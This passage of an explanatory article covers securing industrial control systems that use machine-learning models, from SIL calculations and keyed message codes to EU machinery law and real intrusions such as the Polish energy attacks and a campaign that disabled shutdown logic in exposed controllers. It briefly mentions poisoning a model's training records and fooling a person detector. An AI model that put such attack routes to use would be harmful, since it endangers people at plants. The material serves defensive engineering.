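# Cybersecurity of AI-enabled industrial control systems and the protection of their safety functions

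## Industrial control, safety functions and the place of machine learning

An industrial control system is the set of sensors, controllers, networks and screens that runs a physical process or a machine, such as a refinery column, a water works or a loader in a quarry. It is a type of operational technology (OT), which is programmable equipment that acts on the physical world. Many plants also have a separate safety system, which is idle most of the time and stops the process when it becomes dangerous. Machine-learning models now run in control systems, and some developers want to put them in safety systems too. Whether the safety system still protects people when somebody attacks the control system or the models depends on a few conditions, which can be stated separately.

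### Parts and levels of a control system

The basic unit of industrial control is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. A sensor measures a physical property, such as pressure, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the set point, calculates a correction and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, breaker, switch or motor. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures the result, and the loop repeats, every few milliseconds in some systems and every few minutes in others. Loops can also be nested, so that a slower outer loop supplies the set point for a faster inner one. A model that optimises production often fits naturally into the outer loop, where it determines the set point for a valve's controller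 without commanding the valve directly.

The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that stores the plant's own instructions for logic, timing, counting and feedback control. Operators monitor the process and change set points on a screen.

A plant has many such loops, and engineers usually sort the equipment with the Purdue model, which numbers levels upward from the physical process. Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators, and level 1 holds the programmable controllers. Level 2 has the operator screens and supervisory software for one process, line or cell. Level 3 has the systems that serve the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks.

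### The safety function

Process control serves production by keeping the plant at its set values. A plant that holds those values is usually safe, but that is not enough where a failure can kill people, so the plant also has a safety system.

In a hypothetical plant, a model adjusts the feed and heating of a vessel rated for 20 bar to maximize production. A conventional trip with no learned components closes the feed and cuts the heating when the pressure reaches 17.5 bar. The model is part of process control, while the trip is part of the safety system and may go years without activating in a well-run plant.

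IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for the process industries (IEC, 2003; a 2016 edition has since followed), defines a safety function as one whose purpose is to achieve or maintain a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. Because each function addresses a specific event, the pressure trip protects against overpressure but not against a toxic leak at 5 bar. An instrumented safety function like this one has three parts. A sensor measures the condition, logic decides whether the condition has crossed the limit, and a final element acts on the process. For the vessel, the final elements are a valve on the feed and a breaker on the heater.

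The safe state is the condition in which the hazard cannot occur, which here means that the feed is closed and the heating is off. IEC notes that a process may have to go through intermediate states before reaching the final one, and that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the process. Cutting the power, which is safe for some machines, can therefore be dangerous for others.

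Plants described as having a separate safety system can differ considerably in how that system is separated from process control. IEC requires a control system not built to the safety standard to be separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety system's integrity. The two may exchange operating information, and may even share a device if the owner can show that a failure on the control side leaves the safety function intact. According to NIST, designers used to keep the safety system physically and logically apart from process control, with no connection between them, but some modern products combine the two and may put both in a single device from one vendor.

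### How often a safety function may fail

A trip can fail when it is needed. Standards therefore assign safety functions a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and each level caps the chance of a dangerous failure. If a function has to act no more than about once a year, the cap applies to the average probability that it fails when needed. If it has to act more often or works continuously, the cap applies to the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

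| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10 to 100 times | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

*SIL Calculations* (2024), from the 61508 Association, an industry group that promotes correct use of the standards, shows where such numbers come from. One worked example is a pressure trip much like the vessel's. Three pressure transmitters feed duplicated logic, which closes two shut-off valves. Any two transmitters can trigger the trip, and either valve is enough to complete it.

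A valve can fail in a way that nobody notices until the next test, and the assumed rate of such hidden failures, λ, is 2.1 × 10^-6 per hour. If technicians test the valve every T hours, a hidden failure goes unnoticed for half that interval on average, so the probability that the valve fails on demand is roughly λT/2, or about 9 × 10^-3 with a yearly test (T = 8,760). For two fully independent valves, the same formulas give a probability of about 1.2 × 10^-4 that both fail on demand. But real valves share a manufacturer, a maintenance crew and any dirt in the pipe. If 10% of failures affect both valves at once, as assumed here, these shared failures alone contribute about 9.5 × 10^-4, and the total probability that both fail is 1.05 × 10^-3. Adding the second valve therefore reduces the probability of failure on demand by a factor of nine, compared with nearly eighty if the valves were fully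 independent.

The transmitters add 2.36 × 10^-4 to the probability of failure on demand, and the logic adds 1.9 × 10^-6. The total for the whole trip is 1.29 × 10^-3, or one failure in 777 demands, which is in the SIL 2 band. When the 61508 Association allows for tests that miss some faults and for a larger fraction of shared failures among the transmitters, the trip fails once in 295 demands, which is still SIL 2.

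IEC does not let a designer assume that the vessel's ordinary process control fails dangerously less often than 10^-5 times per hour, or about once in 11 years. If the trip fails once in 777 demands, the two fail together about once in 9,000 years. An attacker who takes over the model invalidates the first figure, because he can create a demand on the trip whenever he likes. Taking over the model does not by itself change the second figure, so based on the reliability figures the trip would still work 776 times out of 777. The risk then depends almost entirely on whether the attacker can also reach the trip. The calculation cannot show this, because it covers random hardware failures and not attacks. The logic is the part of the trip most obviously open to tampering through software, yet it accounts for less than 0.2% of the calculated failures.

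### Safety and security

Safety and security have different meanings in this field, although some languages use the same word for both. Safety concerns physical harm that equipment does to people, property or the environment. Security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and of the systems that hold it. A security breach can cause a safety failure, as when an unauthorized change to a controller's threshold leads to a burst vessel.

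Safety and security specialists have long worked from separate documents. IEC 61508 is the general standard from which IEC 61511 derives, and BSI, the British standards body, hosts a draft third edition of its first part. The draft's scope excludes the precautions that may be needed to keep unauthorised people from damaging a safety system. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the finished edition.

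*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025, is the most direct official attempt to treat safety, security and machine learning together. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the Australian Cyber Security Centre, in collaboration with the AI security centre of the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the national cyber security authorities of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP, several security and networking companies and some Australian infrastructure operators contributed. The guidance is voluntary and is intended for owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

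It covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents, which are software that takes actions on its own using such models. The agencies say that owners may also apply it to older statistical methods. They also count ordinary controller logic and some conventional safety systems as a kind of AI that does not learn. That usage is too broad to be useful here, because it would make the vessel's trip an "AI system". Below, "model" means something that has learned from data.

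### Machine learning at each level

CISA and its partners set out examples of AI use by Purdue level:

| Purdue level | Equipment | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training models and for finding significant deviations |
| 1 | Programmable controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and maintaining a known safe state |
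| 2 | Operator screens, supervisory software for one process or line | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to operators |
| 3 | Site-wide production systems, historians | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for workflows; analysis of plant and office data together, including threat detection |

The agencies' table includes both established and potential uses, so it does not show how common any of them is. Predictive models that work on sensor readings generally appear at levels 0 to 3. Language models appear mostly in the business networks, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. The agencies say that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control environments, because it may be unreliable and can fabricate plausible answers.

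The level 1 list includes models that help to maintain "a known safe state", which is close to performing a safety function, but it does not distinguish this task from load balancing. Owners may also acquire a model unintentionally. CISA notes that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to function, and advises owners to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose such features and let operators turn some of them off.

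### Four roles of a model

The Purdue level describes where a model runs, but safety depends more on how the model's output is used. Models can be grouped into four roles according to that use.

A model may advise people, leaving a person to decide whether to act on its output. In a fictional assessment by CISA and its partners, a model predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the risk they name is that someone replaces a part too early. Human review gives limited protection, however, because the agencies also warn that operators who rely on a model may miss critical safety information when the model fails to detect it.

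A model may set the controls, as on the invented vessel. Nobody reviews each decision, and a wrong output becomes a wrong temperature. CISA urges caution with such "active" systems because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them, and recommends limiting active control that has no human in the loop. (Whether a human could follow a loop that runs every few hundred milliseconds is another matter.)

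An anomaly detector learns what normal readings look like and raises an alarm when readings depart from that pattern. It does not control any valves. If it fails silently, the plant may lose a warning, and if it raises too many false alarms, operators stop paying attention. Neither failure pushes the vessel's pressure towards 20 bar or disables the trip.

Finally, the model may perform the safety function itself, as in a second invented case. A mobile machine works in a yard where people also walk. A camera films the path ahead, and the machine stops if a model detects a person in the picture. The camera is the sensor, the model is the decisive part of the logic, and the brakes are the final element. A model is used because nobody can write down in a few lines what a person looks like to a camera, so no simple threshold like 17.5 bar is available. People cross the path many times a day, so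 the per-hour scale applies. At SIL 2 the machine could have at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of running day and night.

Products close to this case already exist. All About Industries' *Prevent Accidents With AI-Supported Sensor Solution* describes a stereo camera from the sensor maker Sick, with software that recognises people around a mobile machine and gives advisory warnings. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute that has been developing person detection for industrial settings, writes in a white paper that technical and legislative challenges still prevent AI from being deployed in safety-critical environments.

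A trained model that advises the driver by sounding a buzzer becomes a safety function, with no change to its parameters, when it is connected to the brakes and the risk assessment relies on it to stop the machine. Nobody can therefore judge whether a model is safe without knowing what its output is connected to.

### The argument

Suppose now that an attacker has got in. The case that people remain safe runs as follows.

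1. An attacker who controls the model or the control network cannot alter the safety function.
2. The safety function's measurements are true.
3. Its limits cover everything a compromised controller could do.
4. The plant or machine can reach a safe state in time.

So no hazard results. Where a model is itself the safety function, the argument needs two more premises:

5. The model decides rightly on inputs that an attacker has shaped.
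6. Its data and software are those its maker approved.

The first four premises are enough to protect the vessel, and all four are necessary. If the attacker can raise the trip point from 17.5 bar to 25, premise 1 is false and the trip no longer protects the vessel. Even if the trip is untouched, it will not act if its transmitter reads 15 bar while the vessel is at 19 (premise 2). Premise 3 is the one people are most likely to take for granted. A pressure trip limits only pressure, but the model also commands the heating. If the model could make the steel so hot that the vessel no longer held its rated 20 bar, a trip set at 17.5 bar might act too late or not at all. Premise 4 is needed because heat already in the vessel may keep raising the pressure after the trip has acted, and the margin between the trip point and the rated pressure is 2.5 bar.

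The argument applies to the mobile machine only if premise 1 is narrowed. Read literally, the premise fails there, because whoever controls the camera model controls the safety function. It has to mean that an attacker who controls the rest of the machine, including its drive controller and network, cannot alter the stop. Premises 5 and 6 then cover the model itself, and they differ in kind from the others. An engineer can inspect a wire or confirm that there isn't one, but showing that a model will recognise every person, including one in clothing chosen to fool it, takes a kind of evidence that valve failure rates do not provide.

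The conclusion also does not mean that the plant is secure. If an attacker drives the vessel to 17.5 bar every morning and causes a trip, nobody is hurt and, by the argument's standard, the protection has worked. But the owner loses a day's production each time, and may before long consider raising the limit or bypassing the trip.

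## Corruption: the difference between a fault and an attack

The failure figures for the vessel's pressure trip account for sticking valves, but not for someone raising the trip point from 17.5 to 25 bar. European machinery law calls both accidental and deliberate changes "corruption". The two need different defences, and most of the methods safety engineers rely on were designed for accidental changes.

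### What counts as corruption

Corruption is any accidental or deliberate change to software, data or signals that could impair a safety function. *Safety of machinery* (2026), the draft of standard EN 50742 from the European electrotechnical standards body CENELEC, defines it slightly more narrowly, as an accidental or illegitimate modification of machinery data that could result in a hazardous situation. CENELEC distinguishes this from an intervention, which is any action or event, legitimate or not, that changes software or data and so affects how the machine behaves. A technician who installs an approved update intervenes but corrupts nothing. If she mistakenly enters a value of 25 instead of 17.5, she corrupts the data by accident, while an intruder who enters 25 does it on purpose. The stored value is the same in both cases, so inspecting the memory will not show whether the change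 was accidental or deliberate.

Data or software can be wrong because of a random hardware fault, a design error or an attack. No one can predict when a random hardware fault, such as a worn-out memory cell, will occur, but engineers can measure the rate of such faults across many devices. A design error is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. IEC 61508 handles design errors mainly by calling for stricter specification, review and testing as the SIL rises, because failure rates are a poor measure of them.

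A deliberate change is more like a design error, since it can affect every copy in the same way, and it often exploits such an error. But an attacker can create the conditions that trigger the error, rather than waiting for them to occur by chance. Someone looking for a bug may trigger it in an afternoon, even if normal operation would trigger it only once in a thousand years. If the first attempt fails, the attacker can try something else.

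Periodic testing is much less useful against attacks than against random faults. With the valve failure rate used earlier, testing every month instead of every year cuts the probability of a hidden failure from about 9 × 10^-3 to 8 × 10^-4, because hidden faults accumulate at a steady rate between tests. But an intruder can act the day after a test, and altered software may respond correctly during the test and wrongly afterwards.

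### Checksums and keyed codes

Suppose the camera unit on the mobile machine sends the brake controller 100 messages a second, each reporting either a clear path or a person ahead. The camera unit runs a fixed calculation on each message and attaches the result, called a checksum. The brake controller repeats the calculation and rejects the message if its result differs from the checksum.

A 32-bit checksum has 2^32 possible values, so a thoroughly scrambled message has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing the check. Common checksums catch small errors more reliably than this. If interference scrambles one message in a million, the brake controller receives 0.36 scrambled messages an hour and accepts about 8.4 × 10^-11 an hour. That is less than a thousandth of the dangerous failure rate allowed at SIL 3.

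An intruder on the machine's network could change "person ahead" to "path clear" and recompute the checksum to match, because the calculation is public and involves no secret. All 360,000 forged messages in an hour would pass, even with a 64-bit checksum.

A keyed authentication code closes this gap. The sender and receiver share a secret key and calculate the code from the key and the message. An intruder without the key can only guess the code. Codes are usually longer than 32 bits, but even a 32-bit code would take about eight months on average to guess at 100 guesses a second. If the receiver stops the machine at the first bad message, the intruder gets only one guess per stop.

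The keyed code does not prevent every forgery. In Industrial Vehicle Technology International's *What the new cyber security regulations mean for OEMs*, Sylvie Mbayin of the component maker Danfoss Power Solutions gives two examples from farm machinery. In the first, an attacker connected to the machine's data bus changes a command to spray 10 litres into one to spray 100. In the second, the attacker records a genuine command to open a tank and replays it later. A keyed code stops the first attack but not the second, because the recorded message carries a valid code. Catching the replay also requires the message to include a counter or time stamp that the code covers.

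The key also has to be stored in the devices, so an attacker who takes over the camera unit can make it send "path clear" with a valid code. The code only proves that the message came from a holder of the key.

Cryptography also takes time, and CENELEC tells designers to verify that the delay to the safety function does not create a hazard. If the mobile machine is moving at 2 metres per second, an extra 50 milliseconds means it travels another 10 centimetres before it starts to brake.

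### The black channel

Safety messages often share cables and switches with ordinary traffic. Certifying every switch would be expensive, and the owner would have to repeat the work for each replacement. The safety protocols covered by IEC 61784-3 avoid this by treating the whole network between the two safety devices as a "black channel", without relying on its quality.

The devices at each end number the messages, include the identities of sender and receiver, attach a checksum and set a time limit for the next message. These measures let the receiver detect messages that the network has garbled, lost, repeated, delayed, reordered or delivered to the wrong device. When a check fails or the time runs out, the receiver goes to its safe state. The usual limit for undetected communication errors is 1% of the failure rate that the SIL allows, so the limit for SIL 3 is 10^-9 per hour. The camera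 link's rate of 8.4 × 10^-11 per hour is less than a tenth of that.

The protocol "does not trust the network" in the sense that its designers allowed for malfunctions, not attacks. An intruder can read and reproduce message numbers, identities and ordinary checksums. The standard does consider the case where a message from an ordinary device passes for a safety message, but it treats this as an accident.

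The black channel still protects against an attacker who can only cut or delay traffic. If he does, the time limit expires and the machine stops, as it would with a broken cable. The owner may lose a lot of production, but the attacker cannot keep the machine moving. An attacker who can forge messages can prevent the stop, unless the devices add a keyed code or the owner keeps him off the network.

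### Redundancy

Another standard protection against faults is redundancy. If a safety function uses three measuring channels, each with a 0.01 probability of failing, it can be designed so that it is lost only when at least two fail. The probability that exactly two fail is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, or 0.000297, and the probability that all three fail is 0.01³, or 0.000001. The total is about 0.0003, which is about 34 times lower than the failure probability of a single channel.

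The multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that somebody alters all three in the same way, perhaps through the one laptop that technicians use to configure them. The probability of losing the function becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0003, or about 0.0103, which is slightly higher than for a single channel that nobody attacks. Because the altered channels agree with one another, comparing them, which would normally reveal a fault, does not reveal the alteration.

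Engineers already allow for failures with a shared cause, which make up 10% of valve failures in the 61508 Association's example. Experience gives some idea of this fraction when the causes are dirt and bad maintenance, but an attacker tries to raise it to 100%.

Buying the three channels from different makers helps because one flaw no longer exposes all of them. But the attacker needs to compromise only two, and if the same laptop configures all three, using different makers may not slow the attacker down much.

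### Whether an attack can have a probability

SIL calculations need rates, but a plant probably has no records from which to estimate a rate for attacks. The result depends heavily on that estimate, as two invented examples show. Hardware faults make the vessel's process control and trip fail together about once in 9,000 years. If someone attacks the plant once in 50 years and defeats both systems one time in ten, attacks cause a hazard once in 500 years, and hardware faults add little to the total. If attacks happen once in 1,000 years and succeed one time in a hundred, they cause a hazard only once in 100,000 years, and most of the risk comes from hardware.

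CENELEC's draft states that nobody can predict the probability of someone trying to exploit a given vulnerability, and it bars designers from weighing the likelihood of being a target. This is reasonable because past attacks reflect what past attackers wanted and could do, and both can change within a week. A newly published flaw also exposes every machine of the same type at once, so a thousand machines that have run for a year without an attack are much weaker evidence about the next year than a thousand valves that have run for a year without sticking. The rule also prevents a maker from arguing that nobody would bother to attack a packaging machine.

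The argument for estimating likelihood numerically is that owners have limited budgets and have to rank risks somehow. If they refuse to state a likelihood, they will still act on an assumed one, and nobody will be able to check it. Stating a wide range is more honest than giving no estimate. Engineers already use human error rates in safety studies, although those rates also rest partly on judgement.

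CENELEC's draft also uses likelihood. It requires the level of protection to reflect "the likelihood of a successful threat exploitation", which designers can grade from the attacker's capability, the attacker's window of opportunity and the machine's exposure. This likelihood is how easily an attempt would succeed, rather than the chance that somebody makes one, and designers can learn something useful about it by examining the machine.

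A graded answer of this kind is enough to choose defences, but it cannot go into a SIL calculation. A claim that a trip fails dangerously less than 10^-7 times per hour "including attacks" would go well beyond the evidence. It is better to report the two results separately and state that the hardware figure assumes nobody has tampered with the system.

### Security levels and joint guidance

IEC 62443, the main series of security standards for industrial control, grades protection by the attacker instead of by a failure rate:

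| Security level | What the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Deliberate attacks with sophisticated means, moderate resources, knowledge of industrial control and moderate motivation |
| 4 | As level 3, but with extensive resources and high motivation |

The series distinguishes the security level an owner wants (the target), the level a product can provide if properly configured (its capability) and the level the installation actually has. It also divides security into seven areas, such as authentication, system integrity and restricted data flow, and a system can have a different level in each.

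SIL 3 and security level 3 are unrelated grades that happen to share a number. A SIL 1 function on a machine connected to the internet may need stronger security than a SIL 3 function with no outside connection. No formula exists for converting one grade to the other, and the dispute about likelihood makes it doubtful that a good one could exist.

IEC has published two documents on using its safety and security standards together. One of them, the technical report IEC TR 63069 (2019), covers IEC 61508 and IEC 62443. It places the safety system inside a "security environment", an area protected by security measures, and lets safety engineers evaluate their functions on the assumption that those measures work. Safety and security measures must not undermine each other. This approach divides the work clearly and leaves the SIL calculations unchanged. But the whole safety case then depends on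 the security environment, and the SIL does not cover what happens if that environment fails.

IEC TS 63074 (2023), a technical specification for machinery, starts from the safety functions. It then covers vulnerabilities, in the safety-related controls or elsewhere in the machine, that could stop a function from working, and refers to IEC 62443 for countermeasures. This order is more useful for machine builders because they already have a list of safety functions, and it is usually short. Neither document assigns a probability to an attack.

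### The duty in EU law

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, makes protection against corruption a condition for selling a machine in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, an event notice from the Swedish research institute RISE. The Regulation's main definition of machinery requires a drive and at least one moving part, so it covers the mobile machine in the yard but not the pressure vessel on its own.

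Annex III contains the essential health and safety requirements. Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", uses the word without defining it and sets five duties:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- Hardware that transmits signals or data and matters for access to compliance-critical software needs adequate protection "against accidental or intentional corruption". Where relevant, the machine must also collect evidence of interventions in that hardware.
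- The maker must identify the software and data that are critical for compliance with the safety requirements, and give them the same adequate protection.
- The machine must identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely, and provide this information "at all times in an easily accessible form".
- The machine must collect evidence of "a legitimate or illegitimate intervention in the software", and of any modification of the software or its configuration.

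Section 1.2.1, on control systems, treats attacks, faults and design errors separately. Under point (a), control systems must withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". This duty applies "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks". Under points (b) and (c), faults in the hardware or logic, and errors in the logic, "shall not lead to hazardous situations", with no such qualification. The legal requirement is therefore weaker for attacks than for faults. This seems realistic, but it leaves room for argument about what is foreseeable and what is adequate. Stein and Sonnenburg (2025), in *Von der Schwachstelle zur Norm*, report that the European Commission plans to publish a guide explaining the terms by January 2027, with one of five working groups assigned to the sections on corruption.

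Point (d) matters for machines that learn. The maker's risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. If the mobile machine adjusted its own stopping distance from experience, it would break this rule whenever the new distance could be too short. (Outside assessment of learned safety components is a separate obligation.)

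Point (f) requires the machine to keep a tracing log of data about interventions, and of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" must also record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep it for one year. Both records serve "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. They may help to establish afterwards what somebody changed, but they do not prevent changes.

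### EN 50742

The Regulation does not explain how to meet these duties. EN 50742 is meant to do so for section 1.1.9 and for points (a) and (f) of section 1.2.1. Point (d), on limits and learning, is outside the standard's stated scope.

The standard has missed the deadline of 20 January 2026 that the European Commission set for standards of this kind in an annex to its standardisation request. CENELEC's consultation on the December 2025 draft ran until 27 February. *Draft standard prEN 50742*, an article last amended on 5 October 2026 by IBF Solutions, a vendor of machine-safety software, reports that a final draft is with the national standards bodies for the concluding vote. If the vote fails, the technical body may recommend what to do next and CENELEC's Technical Board decides, as CENELEC's *Formal Vote* explains. Even after publication, a maker who follows the standard gains a legal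 presumption of conformity only once the EU's Official Journal cites it. The details below are from the December 2025 draft, and the final text may differ.

The designer begins with an ordinary risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, to list the hazards and the safety functions that address them. In the threat assessment that follows, the designer describes the surroundings in which the machine will work, identifies the interfaces through which somebody could affect safety, and removes the vulnerabilities he can, for instance by disabling a port that only the developers needed. He must mitigate those he cannot remove, perhaps with a login. For any vulnerabilities that remain, the instructions must include precautions for the user, such as never connecting the machine to an untrusted network.

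CENELEC interprets "connection" broadly, to include a single wire, a card reader, power supply wires and a service tool that somebody plugs in once a year.

From this point the maker can follow either of two routes. Approach A is for makers who do not use IEC 62443. They assign each safety function a safety-related security level (SRSL), based on how easily an attack could succeed and on whether the injury would be reversible:

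| Level | When it applies | Checks on safety software | Checks on messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRSL0 | Completely isolated safety system | No additional requirement | No additional requirement |
| SRSL1 | Low attack potential, or moderate if the harm is reversible | At start-up, for example by checksum | Integrity check |
| SRSL2 | Moderate attack potential, or significant if the harm is reversible | At start-up and periodically, for example by checksum; proof of origin at installation | Integrity check |
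| SRSL3 | Significant or critical attack potential, for example with an internet connection | Cryptographic, at start-up and periodically; secure boot; proof of origin at installation | Cryptographic protocol that rejects altered or replayed messages |

The mobile machine can kill someone, so the allowance for reversible harm does not apply. If its maker services it over the internet, the stop function will probably need SRSL3. If the maker removes the remote connection and leaves only a service socket in a locked cabinet, SRSL1 or SRSL2 may be enough.

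The draft uses checksums again at SRSL1 and SRSL2, although an attacker can recompute them. Both levels also require authentication and authorisation before any change, and SRSL2 adds proof of origin, such as a digital signature, when someone installs the software. An intruder who gets past the login on an SRSL1 machine could still replace the safety software and its checksum together, and the start-up check would pass. SRSL1 therefore depends heavily on the judgement that an attack is unlikely to succeed.

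Approach B is for makers who already work with IEC 62443. They follow its development process and meet selected requirements at security level 2 for authentication, use control, integrity and availability, and at level 1 for restricted data flow and response to events. The draft sets no requirement for confidentiality. The levels are the same for every machine, however exposed it is. The maker of an internet-connected machine would need SRSL3 under Approach A, but under Approach B could start from a level defined in terms of attackers with simple means and few resources. CENELEC says both routes are equally permissible, but it is not obvious from the draft that they give equal protection.

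CENELEC also specifies what the logging duty requires. Under Approach A, the log must show the type of each intervention, allow events to be put in order, and record its own deletion. It must keep at least the last intervention of each type and hold each record for five years. Where digital evidence is not reasonably practicable, a broken seal is enough. An attempt that changes nothing need not be logged, so the log may not show an owner that somebody has been trying to get in.

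The draft asserts that vulnerabilities "cannot create new hazards" and can only weaken the protection against existing ones. This is physically true, since software cannot add energy that the machine does not have. But risk assessors may have dismissed a hazard because normal control would never cause it. For example, if nobody expected the controller to overheat the vessel's steel with the heater, there may be no safety function against overheating, and so nothing for an SRSL to apply to. A designer who relies on the assertion should first check that the list of hazards does not assume the controller operates normally.

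The standard does not cover the role of the user or machinery installed before its publication. According to IBF Solutions, machines often last 20 years or more, so many of those in use in 2040 will predate the standard.

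## Network intrusion: how attackers reach industrial controllers

The argument for safety functions assumes that an attacker has already got into the control network, so it matters how easily attackers get in and what they can do there. An intrusion here means gaining the ability to read from or write to that network without permission. Reading does no immediate harm, but it shows the attacker which controllers the plant has, what programs they run and which measurements are normal.

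Write access is more dangerous than read access. An intruder on the vessel's network could raise the heating's temperature set point, replace a controller's logic so that it responds differently to the same readings, or make the operators' screens display 15 bar while the pressure climbs. He could also manipulate the model that optimises production by changing its input readings or by altering the historian's records, which the model's maker may use to train the next version. Many industrial protocols do not check who sent a command, so he may not need a software flaw for any of this.

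### Routes into the plant

Many attackers start on the office network, where a stolen password or a fraudulent email gives them access to a computer. They then look for a machine that also connects to the plant, such as a server that engineers log in to from their desks. Engineers and vendors also log in from outside, usually through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that ends at a device on the plant's boundary. Anyone with a valid password for that device gets the same access as the engineer.

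Some controllers are connected directly to the internet, occasionally without the owner's knowledge, because a contractor set them up that way. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 44% of respondents named internet-reachable devices as an initial entry point for attackers, up from 33% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). These percentages are based on answers from people who work in the field, not a count of intrusions, and respondents could not report intrusions they had missed.

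Attackers can also get in through suppliers, because a plant has to accept software from them. The share of respondents naming a compromised supplier rose from 21% to 30%. The share naming removable media, such as the USB drives and laptops that carry patches into isolated plants, rose from 15% to 24%. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), the security company's industrial team, describes two cases in which attackers replaced genuine software updates with their own on the way to the customer. It expects most industrial companies to find such attacks very hard to defend against on their own.

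AI products add a route through the cloud. In the SANS survey, 37% of organisations were using or piloting AI for automation, optimisation or process control. Among the deployments already in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents were unsure about another 26%. The AI platform, the cloud host and the controller vendor are typically separate parties, and Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey report, found that none of them documents whether the combined system can send commands.

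If the vessel's optimiser ran in the cloud, an attacker with a stolen account there could send new set points through the plant's firewall, which has to let the model's commands pass. Hoffman recommends checks between the model and the controller that reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast values can change and require a person to approve safety-related changes. These checks work equally well against an intruder and a faulty model, as long as the intruder cannot change them.

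### The attacks on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, an attacker targeted at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant serving nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* found that the attacker entered the farms through the boundary device at each substation. The device's VPN was reachable from the internet and required only a password. Many of the controllers behind it still had their default passwords.

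The attacker disabled the units that connect the farms to their grid operators. The operators lost remote control, but the farms kept generating. At two sites he also disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults, so isolating a fault there would have depended on protection elsewhere in the grid. At the large heat plant, where signs of intrusion went back to March, he had privileged accounts across the company's network, but security software on the computers blocked his data-destroying malware.

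A smaller heat plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, lost its steam turbine the same morning. Its staff first suspected maintenance contractors. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how investigators traced the attack back to a wind farm. The attacker had used the farm's mobile router to enter a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with its equipment. On that network he found one of the heat plant's controllers, which still had its default password. He explored the plant's network for a week, then put several controllers into stop mode and locked them with his own password.

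The operators reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups, and customers did not lose heat or electricity. The mobile network was private, meaning separate from the internet, but any device on it could connect to any other. CERT Polska found that this configuration was common in Poland and now advises plants to treat such networks as untrusted.

The attacker's identity remains disputed. CERT Polska named Static Tundra, a group linked to Russia's FSB, while the security companies Dragos and ESET suggested the military-intelligence group Sandworm, according to Rescana's *CERT Polska Report*.

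### The campaign against exposed US controllers

Since at least March 2026, a group affiliated with Iran has disrupted controllers in US government facilities, water systems and energy companies. The attackers rent servers, install the controller manufacturers' programming software on them, and use it to connect to badly configured controllers that are reachable from the internet. The main account is the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued with six other US agencies on 7 April and updated on 22 July.

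At one site, the attackers loaded a program that kept the ordinary control logic but added instructions that overrode those keeping the process within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without operators being warned. The shutdown logic at these sites was apparently in a controller that the attackers could reprogram. Premise 1 of the argument is false for any plant built that way, however reliable its shutdown valves and sensors are. The agencies report operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases.

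For Rockwell controllers, the agencies advise owners to turn the physical mode switch to "run". This generally prevents anyone from loading new programs over the network, although an intruder may still be able to change ordinary operating values.

In August the FBI, CISA and three other agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts against internet-exposed Siemens controllers. Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers* (2026) reports that the affected products include a series made for safety functions. The agencies described the activity as reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. Earlier, on 26 and 27 July, a coordinated attack hit the control systems of more than 30 community water utilities in Minnesota. Researchers suspect an Iran-linked group, based only on the timing and choice of targets.

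### A wrecked refrigeration plant and malware that deleted itself

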